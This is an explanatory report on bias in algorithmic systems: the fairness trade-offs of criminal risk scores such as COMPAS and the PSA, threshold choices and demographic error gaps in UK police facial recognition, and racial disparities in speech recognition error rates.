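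That result concerns a score that a court has already cut into "high" and "low". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar one for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so a score of 30% means a 30% risk.
- People who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
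- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate, p. If x is the average score of people who won't reoffend and y is the average score of those who will, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to:

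p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x

With a base rate of 50%, this requires 1 − y to equal x. With a base rate of 30%, it requires 0.3 × (1 − y) to equal 0.7 × x. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 0% for everyone who won't reoffend and 100% for everyone who will.

When base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as a score always meets all three conditions. That score is useless for deciding whom to release, but more informative solutions may also exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided.

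### The same disparity can have different causes

At least four different causes could produce the COMPAS false positive rates of 45% for one group and 23% for another, so the term "outcome bias" describes the result without identifying its source.

One possible reason is that the score is faulty. COMPAS clearly overstated women's risk. Among people it rated high risk, 61.2% of the men but only 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

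Evidence of a similar fault for race is more disputed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) compares Black defendants with otherwise similar people and estimates that being Black raised the COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. Such estimates can adjust only for recorded differences.

They also trained a simple model on the COMPAS data to predict the ratings COMPAS had given, and found that it widened the racial gap. Their measure of the ratio between the groups, where 1 means equal treatment, fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.37 in the model's predictions. They conclude that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own training data. But the test shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerates its disparities, which is weaker evidence about what COMPAS itself did with criminal records.

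Different base rates are the second possible cause, as in the 40% and 17% example. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether people of different races in the same COMPAS risk group reoffended at different times. It detected no racial disparity over short follow-up periods and suggests that housing, employment and social support may matter more as time passes.

Biased records can produce the same table. Suppose that 500 people in each group commit new crimes, but police catch all 500 in the first group and only 300 in the second. The recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, although the groups behaved identically. If the police caught people in the second group regardless of their scores, then 60% of the 200 they missed were flagged, the same share as among those they caught. These are the 120 people the table lists as wrongly flagged, so every flag in the second group was correct.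 The actual false positive rates would be 40% in the first group and zero in the second.

Nobody knows how far arrest records depart from actual crime, but the gap could be large. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

The fourth possible cause is the rule that turns a score into a decision. If a court detains everyone above a threshold and releases everyone else, a false positive means an innocent person loses their freedom. But some agencies use risk scores to choose who gets extra help, and a false positive may benefit the person in that case. Moving the threshold also changes the disparity, as it did when the newsroom counted only high scores.

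*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves that error rates alone can't always distinguish between such causes. The paper describes two ways to score loan applicants. One score uses a feature that reveals little except the applicant's group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The other uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and also differs between the groups. Many people would object to using the profession but accept using wealth. Yet the paper constructs a case in which scores, groups and outcomes are related in the same way for both. Any test based only on those three quantities, including every rate in the COMPAS table, must then give the same result for both scores.

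### Different thresholds for different groups

Developers can change a disparity after training without altering the model. Hardt and colleagues do this by giving each group its own threshold. The following invented example uses a perfectly calibrated score.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: new arrests | Group B: people | Group B: new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 700 | 140 |
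| 60% | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |

If a court flags everyone with a score of 60% or more, the false positive rate is 36% in group A and 15% in group B. Raising the threshold for group A to 80% lowers its rate to 12%. To match group B's 15% exactly, the court would also have to flag about 13% of the people in group A who scored 60%, chosen at random.

After the change, the court wrongly flags 120 fewer people in group A but misses 180 more who will have a new arrest, which raises the group's false negative rate from 16% to 52%. Over both groups, the share of wrong predictions rises from 25% to 28%. The change also weakens predictive parity, because the risk among flagged people rises from 70% to 80% in group A but stays at 67% in group B.

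Hardt and colleagues measured the cost on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay, and among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

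Matching both kinds of error across groups reduces a lender's profits because the lender has to predict as badly for every group as it does for the group that is hardest to predict. A lender's profits don't measure what a court would lose under the same rules.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai provide figures for COMPAS, although they retrained a model instead of moving thresholds. Requiring similar shares of high-risk ratings for each group lowered accuracy by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. The number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk seems to have fallen from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250. (The article's labels for the two kinds of error are inconsistent, but this reading fits its discussion.)

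They argue that much of this loss in accuracy is illusory. The model became worse at predicting arrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the lost accuracy reflected only how well the model predicted what police would do. That is a good reason to distrust the 31%, but it doesn't show that the adjusted model predicts crime any better because, as they point out, there is no reliable data on who commits crimes.

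Group-specific thresholds also face a serious legal obstacle in the United States. A court that used them would treat defendants differently because of race, which the Constitution allows only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex. Developers can often find several equally accurate models instead and choose the one with the smallest disparity, without using race in any individual decision. This is worth doing, but Chouldechova's identity implies that every imperfect model with equal PPV will still have unequal error rates as long as recorded base rates differ.

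The moral objection to separate thresholds is that two people in the example have the same 60% risk, but the court flags only the one in group B. Hardt and colleagues reply that somebody has to bear the burden of the score's uncertainty. Under a single threshold, much of it falls on people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble. Separate thresholds shift the burden to the decision-maker, who can pay for better predictions. This argument works well for a bank, which loses its own money, but less well for a court, because much of the burden would fall on the victims of any further crimes, who can't improve the software.

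Using the false positive rate as a target is also a problem because arresting more low-risk people can lower it. Suppose Broward County police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents for trivial offences, and all had received low scores and not been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. The statistics would look fairer, but the 805 people wrongly flagged would be no better off, and police would have arrested 1,000 more people.

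### What judges do with the scores

The tools courts use now are mostly simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also adds a flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these results into a recommendation. Dozens of US jurisdictions give the PSA to judges, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

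COMPAS is still a prominent tool, and the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which dates from the 1990s, is among the most widely used in the world for sentencing and probation. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) looked for courts or parole boards that used more advanced machine learning and found only one, Pennsylvania's parole board.

Criminal risk scores are moderately accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which would be 50% if the scores were random. In a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, this chance was between 64% and 73%.

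A 2018 study in *Science Advances* found that people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that the study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those questions concern a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi raise the more important problem that participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. Judges don't get that feedback, and people did considerably worse in studies without it.

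A score affects defendants only if it changes decisions, and so far the changes have been small. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. When defendants scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners granted release without bail in 45% of cases if they saw the PSA and 58% if they didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest or similar incident, against 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

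Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations: the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in that county, and bail had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it. A perfect prediction of who will reoffend wouldn't identify those people. Imai and colleagues therefore propose scoring defendants by what would happen under each possible decision, instead of by their risk if the judge does nothing.

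Their own experiment took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges still required cash bail in 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and in 72% if they had. The PSA was much more lenient than these judges. An analysis of the Wisconsin experiment found the reverse, with the PSA recommending cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. Whether a risk score makes a court harsher therefore depends on how harsh the court already is.

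Frequent overrides are good for defendants if judges have useful information that the software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct.

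Judges can also create a disparity that isn't in a tool's recommendations when they override them. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges departed from its advice and found that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences, while being Black predicted longer ones. Judges may have had legitimate reasons that the data don't record, but prejudice would produce the same pattern. Correcting the tool's scores would not remove a disparity that comes from overrides. A court would have to compare, for each group, how often its judges reject the advice and in which direction.

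## Why does facial recognition misidentify some groups more often, and what has reduced the errors?

A facial recognition system scores how alike two faces are, and, as with criminal risk scores, someone has to decide how high the score must be before anyone acts on it. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. If the lists for two strangers are too similar, the system mistakes one for the other.

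### Three tasks with one name

"Facial recognition" can mean any of three tasks, and results for one often don't apply to the others.

Classification sorts faces into categories such as male and female. It doesn't identify anyone.

Verification compares two photographs, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. NIST measures it on pairs of people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart than people paired at random.

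Search compares one photograph, called the probe, with a whole database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return somebody even though the person in the probe isn't in the database.

Errors that hardly matter in verification can become common in a search, because a search makes many comparisons. Suppose the false match rate is one in ten million for group A and ten in ten million for group B, and errors are independent across comparisons. A search of 180,000 photographs would then produce at least one false match 1.8% of the time for group A and 16% of the time for group B. With 19 million photographs, those figures would rise to 85% and nearly 100%, so a larger database needs a stricter threshold.

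### The audits that made the problem public

The best-known finding is about classifying faces by sex. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but the worst of them got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time. The study didn't test identification, so 34.7% isn't the rate at which facial recognition misidentifies Black women, though people sometimes cite it that way.

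Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had released new versions, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. All five companies could have read the first study, so being named in it probably helped prompt the improvements. But an outside audit can't show what the companies changed.

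NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects evaluated 189 algorithms for verification and search. Privacy SOS, a campaigning website, quotes its main result for verification, which was that false positives were more common for Asian and Black people than for White people, and the differences "often ranged from a factor of 10 to 100 times". But the algorithms varied a great deal. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* quotes NIST's finding that some developers' search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives.

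The industry replied that large ratios can describe very small risks. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the 0.01% for White men. Only four of 116 algorithms tested on US police photographs had a rate above 1% for any group. This is a fair point about unlocking a phone, but it is much weaker for police searches, because a false match rate of 0.1% would produce about 180 wrong candidates in a database of 180,000 similar people.

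The best algorithms have improved since then, but evidence about the remaining gaps looks contradictory. In a 2021 test of searches, NIST reported that the more accurate algorithms made so few errors that differences by sex and race were insignificant. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a much larger disparity reported by the Federation of American Scientists. The top-performing system in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

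Both results can be true. The ratio of 358 compares two narrow groups that differ in region, sex and age, so it will be larger than the gap between all women and all men. It also doesn't measure how common the errors are. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher one would be about one in 28,000, which is tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching millions of photographs.

### Training faces, cameras and test sets

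The best evidence that training data matter comes from NIST's 2019 comparison of algorithms from different countries. Most algorithms made more false matches on East Asian faces than on White faces. But several developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, so these faces can't be inherently hard to tell apart. The Chinese developers probably trained on many more of them, although NIST could not check this without the companies' training data.

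In experiments, training on equal numbers of faces from each group has not minimised the differences in accuracy. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained face recognition networks 42 times with different proportions of men and women. Equal proportions did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set had more men. Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained only on African faces was less biased across racial groups than one trained on a balanced set. A shortage of faces from some group can cause errors, but the mix that minimises the disparity may be unequal, and developers have to find it by testing.

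Cameras also contribute to these errors. A camera that sets its exposure for the whole scene can leave little visible detail in a dark face against a bright wall. Cook and colleagues (2019) had 363 volunteers use 11 commercial systems for taking face photographs, then compared the photographs using a single matching algorithm. Photographs of people with darker skin matched other photographs of the same person less well, but the size of this effect depended on the camera system, and it almost vanished with the best one. Since the matching algorithm stayed the same, better cameras and lighting can remove much of this disparity.

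Poor exposure explains missed matches better than false matches, because it makes two photographs of the same person look less alike. NIST found large differences in false matches between groups even among good-quality photographs from immigration applications.

A test set with few darker-skinned faces can hide a system's errors on them, though it doesn't cause those errors. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of the faces in one standard benchmark and 86% in another.

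### 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody photographs

A test of the Cognitec software used by British police shows that the threshold can matter as much as any of these causes. Police forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, they make about 25,000 searches a month, usually with images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media.

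The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. It compared photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76) with roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in the other 3,914.

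With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database. The next table shows results at five thresholds. The "found" column is the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database, and the other columns are false positive identification rates.

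| Threshold | Found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

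At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 100 times as high for Asian volunteers as for White volunteers, and about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men. Reporting the rate by race alone would have hidden how much higher it was for Black women.

The ratio of 100 between Asian and White volunteers is very uncertain. The 0.04% rate for White volunteers has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what we would see if only one volunteer had a false match. One more or one fewer would change the ratio enormously. The gap of 4 percentage points, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to less than four but widens the gap to 32 percentage points, so a critic and a defender of the software could each choose the measure that supports their case.

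Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives but created a different disparity. The software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to the person in the probe image, but it may matter to the victim of the crime.

False positives in these searches directly harm people in the database, rather than the person in the probe, because they may become suspects for resembling someone else. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so which groups are harmed depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of wrong top candidates when the laboratory gave each group's probes equal weight, and 9% when it weighted them to match recent arrests. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Even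 when the probes were weighted to match arrests, Asian men were 27% of the wrong top candidates, compared with 7% of the arrests.

The real database differs from the test database in size and composition. If its photographs have the same mix as recent arrests, about 69% show White men and 1% show Black women, whereas each group makes up one-sixth of the test database. A search for a White man would compare him with more than 400 times as many White men as in the test, while a search for a Black woman would compare her with about six times as many Black women. At any threshold, false positives would probably be more common for both groups, and the gap between the groups smaller. The test is good evidence that the algorithm treats groups differently, but its percentages aren't estimates of how often real searches go wrong.

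### The higher threshold that lasted a month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

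According to the council's documents, the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex. They also recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Police have good reason to care about lost leads. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes how South Wales Police used facial recognition to help find Craig Walters, who had attacked a woman after following her off a bus. They arrested him within 48 hours, and a court later jailed him for life.

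Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% can't show who is right, because these figures count every search that returned someone, whether or not the match was correct. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and the laboratory's error rates applied. Then in every 100 searches, about 15 suspects would be in the database, all 14 matches at the higher threshold would be correct, and around 41 of the original 56 results would have contained only the wrong people. Police would have lost very few correct matches by raising the threshold.

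But the images police search with are often blurred or badly lit, unlike most of the laboratory's photographs. Genuine matches then get lower scores, so a higher threshold could remove many correct leads as well. Police forces could find out whether it does by recording which candidates turned out to be the right person.

The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* puts the chance of finding the right person at "over 99%" at the operational setting. The laboratory's results suggest that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differ most clearly.

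Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it complains that it learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Thresholds have the same effect in other software. ID Tech Wire reports that in an earlier test of NEC's NeoFace, the laboratory found no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 and a statistically significant imbalance at 0.58 and below. Each algorithm has its own scale, so thresholds can't be compared between algorithms. Giving each ethnic group its own threshold would face the same objections as group-specific thresholds in court, and police may not know the ethnicity of someone in a blurred image.

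### A replacement that made no errors in the laboratory

A better algorithm can reduce false positives without losing as many correct matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the Home Office's chosen replacement on the same volunteers. Idemia's software scores matches on a different scale, and at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 it found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, so the test showed no disparity between groups.

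Much of the improvement seems to come from the model itself. Researchers can compare the two algorithms at settings where their overall false positive rates are similar.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups for Idemia at this setting. The test can't separate the effect of each model's design from the effect of the faces that each company trained on. Other research suggests that design matters by itself. Dooley and colleagues (2023) compared types of neural network for face recognition and found that the choice of network affected how biased the results were. They also searched for designs that were both accurate and fair, and found some that beat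 existing methods of reducing bias.

The software's age is another factor. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A Cognitec manager said that the later versions had "significantly minimized bias". If so, a software update might have reduced the disparity years earlier.

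In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the new algorithm "without bias". But the laboratory found that differences reappeared outside the range of perfect thresholds. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the software found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

The perfect range, between the highest score for two different people (3051) and the lowest score for a genuine match (3981), may also shrink in real use. Blurred probe images would lower some of the genuine scores, and a database with 100 times as many faces would probably contain closer lookalikes. If the two sets of scores then overlapped, police would again have to choose between missed suspects and false matches.

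In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' letter *Facial recognition technology* (2026) asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias, and whether forces were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot. The Home Office partly answered on 4 November, when it announced that forces could roll out the replacement "from next year". The replacement was therefore not yet in general use eleven months after the government published the test results.

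### How a match becomes an arrest

The Home Office's main defence of the current system is human review. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. Search results count as intelligence rather than evidence, and officers must find other evidence before they act.

The arrest of Robert Williams shows how such checks can fail. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search using a poor-quality image from the shop's security video returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams, who is Black. Detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams. Officers arrested him at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped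 the case.

The line-up did not independently confirm the match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the two would be likely to notice the resemblance. Clearing Williams would have required other evidence, such as his location at the time. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not make arrests based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

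Britain has had similar cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cites a February 2026 report that police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. According to police chiefs' documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, but this is weak reassurance if forces don't keep good records.

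In a report published in November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which searches existing images. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, but police did not always log their use of the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that inspectors found some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence".

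UK police inspectors found that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had urged forces the year before to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation. More searches mean more false matches unless the error rate falls.

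Even a reviewer who knows the rules has a difficult task, because the software picks the most similar faces from millions and so the wrong candidates also look like the suspect. White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training can help even though ordinary experience may not.

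Human review also doesn't reduce the ratio between groups' error rates unless reviewers correct a larger share of the errors for the worst-affected group. If reviewers rejected 90% of wrong candidates of every ethnicity, the rate of searches with an uncorrected false match at Cognitec's threshold of 0.80 would fall from about 5.5% to 0.55% for Black people and from 0.04% to 0.004% for White people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio would be the same. Psychologists have also found that people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, which could make the ratio higher. The laboratory did not test human review, so its results can't show how much of the bias officers correct.

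Human review helps but is not enough on its own. It works best as the second of three safeguards, after a similarity threshold that keeps most wrong candidates off the list and before a requirement for evidence unrelated to the suspect's face.

### Choosing whom to scan

Even software that never made a mistake could affect some groups more than others, because police officers decide when to use it. South Wales Police let officers photograph people with a smartphone and search for their faces on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) cites figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch showing that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025 but about 7% of the local population. People from ethnic minorities made up 11% of those arrested in the area.

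This is deployment bias, and a more accurate algorithm would not change it. The numbers are small, at 271 people including 14 children, and the figures don't show whether officers had good grounds for each scan. Population isn't an ideal comparison because police don't stop people at random. Arrests are a closer comparison but may reflect the same policing habits. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

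A police force can also stop using a system while it investigates. Essex Police paused live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The government plans to put some of these safeguards into law. In November 2026 it promised independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

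William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, now oversees police use of biometrics. He welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), and asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. Those details matter because the police had an independent test that found bias and a setting that reduced it, but were free to change the setting back, as they did in 2024.

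## Why does speech recognition make more errors for some speakers?

Most current speech recognisers have two parts. An audio encoder converts a recording into lists of numbers that represent its sounds, and a decoder turns those numbers into text, favouring sequences of words that were common in its training data. For example, "sea" and "see" sound the same, but after "I can" the decoder will nearly always write "see".

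Language models, which predict likely words, help speech recognisers avoid many mistakes. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) compares one recogniser with and without a language model. On interviews with African American speakers, adding the language model cut the number of target words the recogniser got wrong from 12,734 to 8,283. Confusions with similar-sounding words fell from 1,006 to 277.

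The encoder may misrepresent sounds that were rare in its training recordings. The decoder may replace an unexpected word with a more common one. If the encoder's output carries little information about the speech, the decoder may also produce fluent text that nobody spoke.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known evidence comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers, using 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

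The gap was wider among the worst transcripts, with more than half the words wrong in 23% of clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of clips of White speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues found that vocabulary couldn't explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that either group used. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words somewhat better than the White speakers' words.

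Finally, they found 206 phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a White speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Since the words were identical, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, which did roughly the job that encoders do now. They thought the companies had probably trained these models on too little speech from Black people.

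The test shows that a gap can arise even when the wording is identical. It can't rule out that grammar also has an effect, because phrases that both groups say word for word are unlikely to contain grammar that only one group uses.

### Pronunciation and grammar

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured one pronunciation feature, dropping a final consonant (as in "tes" for "test"), and one grammatical feature, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "They walking too fast"). They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which also supplied the recordings of Black speakers for the 2020 study.

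Word error rates were 10 to 14 percentage points higher when the speaker left out "is" or "are". Dropping a consonant raised error rates by about three points at most, and that effect disappeared in stricter analyses for four of the five systems.

Grammar therefore seems to matter more than the 2020 study suggested. But part of the effect may come from recognisers "correcting" the speaker. If the software writes "they're walking too fast", that counts as one error in four words, a rate of 25%, even though the meaning is intact. Mojarad and Tang also had to compare different utterances, and the ones without the verb may have been harder to transcribe for other reasons.

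Differences in how speakers pronounce vowels may also cause errors. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for White speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. This partly answers the objection that region could explain the gap in the 2020 study, whose Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and whose White speakers lived in California.

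Scott and colleagues link the errors mainly to two vowel patterns. Some people pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and the software sometimes transcribed their "caught" as "cot". Others pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike.

The evidence is too limited to show that these vowels cause the gap. Each group had only four speakers, who read from word lists. The three speech features with published counts coincided with 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made for African American speakers.

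### Old tapes and noisy rooms

Some of the measured gap may come from recording equipment. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on the same collection of African American interviews. Whisper's word error rate was 56% for taped interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, and between 25% and 27% for digital recordings from Georgia.

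The researchers then tested Whisper on 316 utterances by African American residents from a professionally recorded documentary about Princeville. The error rate was 29%, about half the rate for the tapes. People may speak more carefully in front of a film crew, so the recording equipment may not explain the whole difference.

This matters for the 2020 study because 21 of its 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, the site with the highest error rates. The Princeville speakers also used the most features of African American English, so the effect of the dialect can't be separated from that of the tapes in these interviews. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) acknowledges a similar problem and adds that transcribers may have followed different conventions for different collections.

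*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared utterances with similar levels of background noise from 18 Black and 16 White online maths tutors. Whisper's word error rate was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for White tutors. For short phrases that both groups had said, the rates were 58% and 52%. Poor recordings probably explain some of the 2020 gap, but they don't explain all of it.

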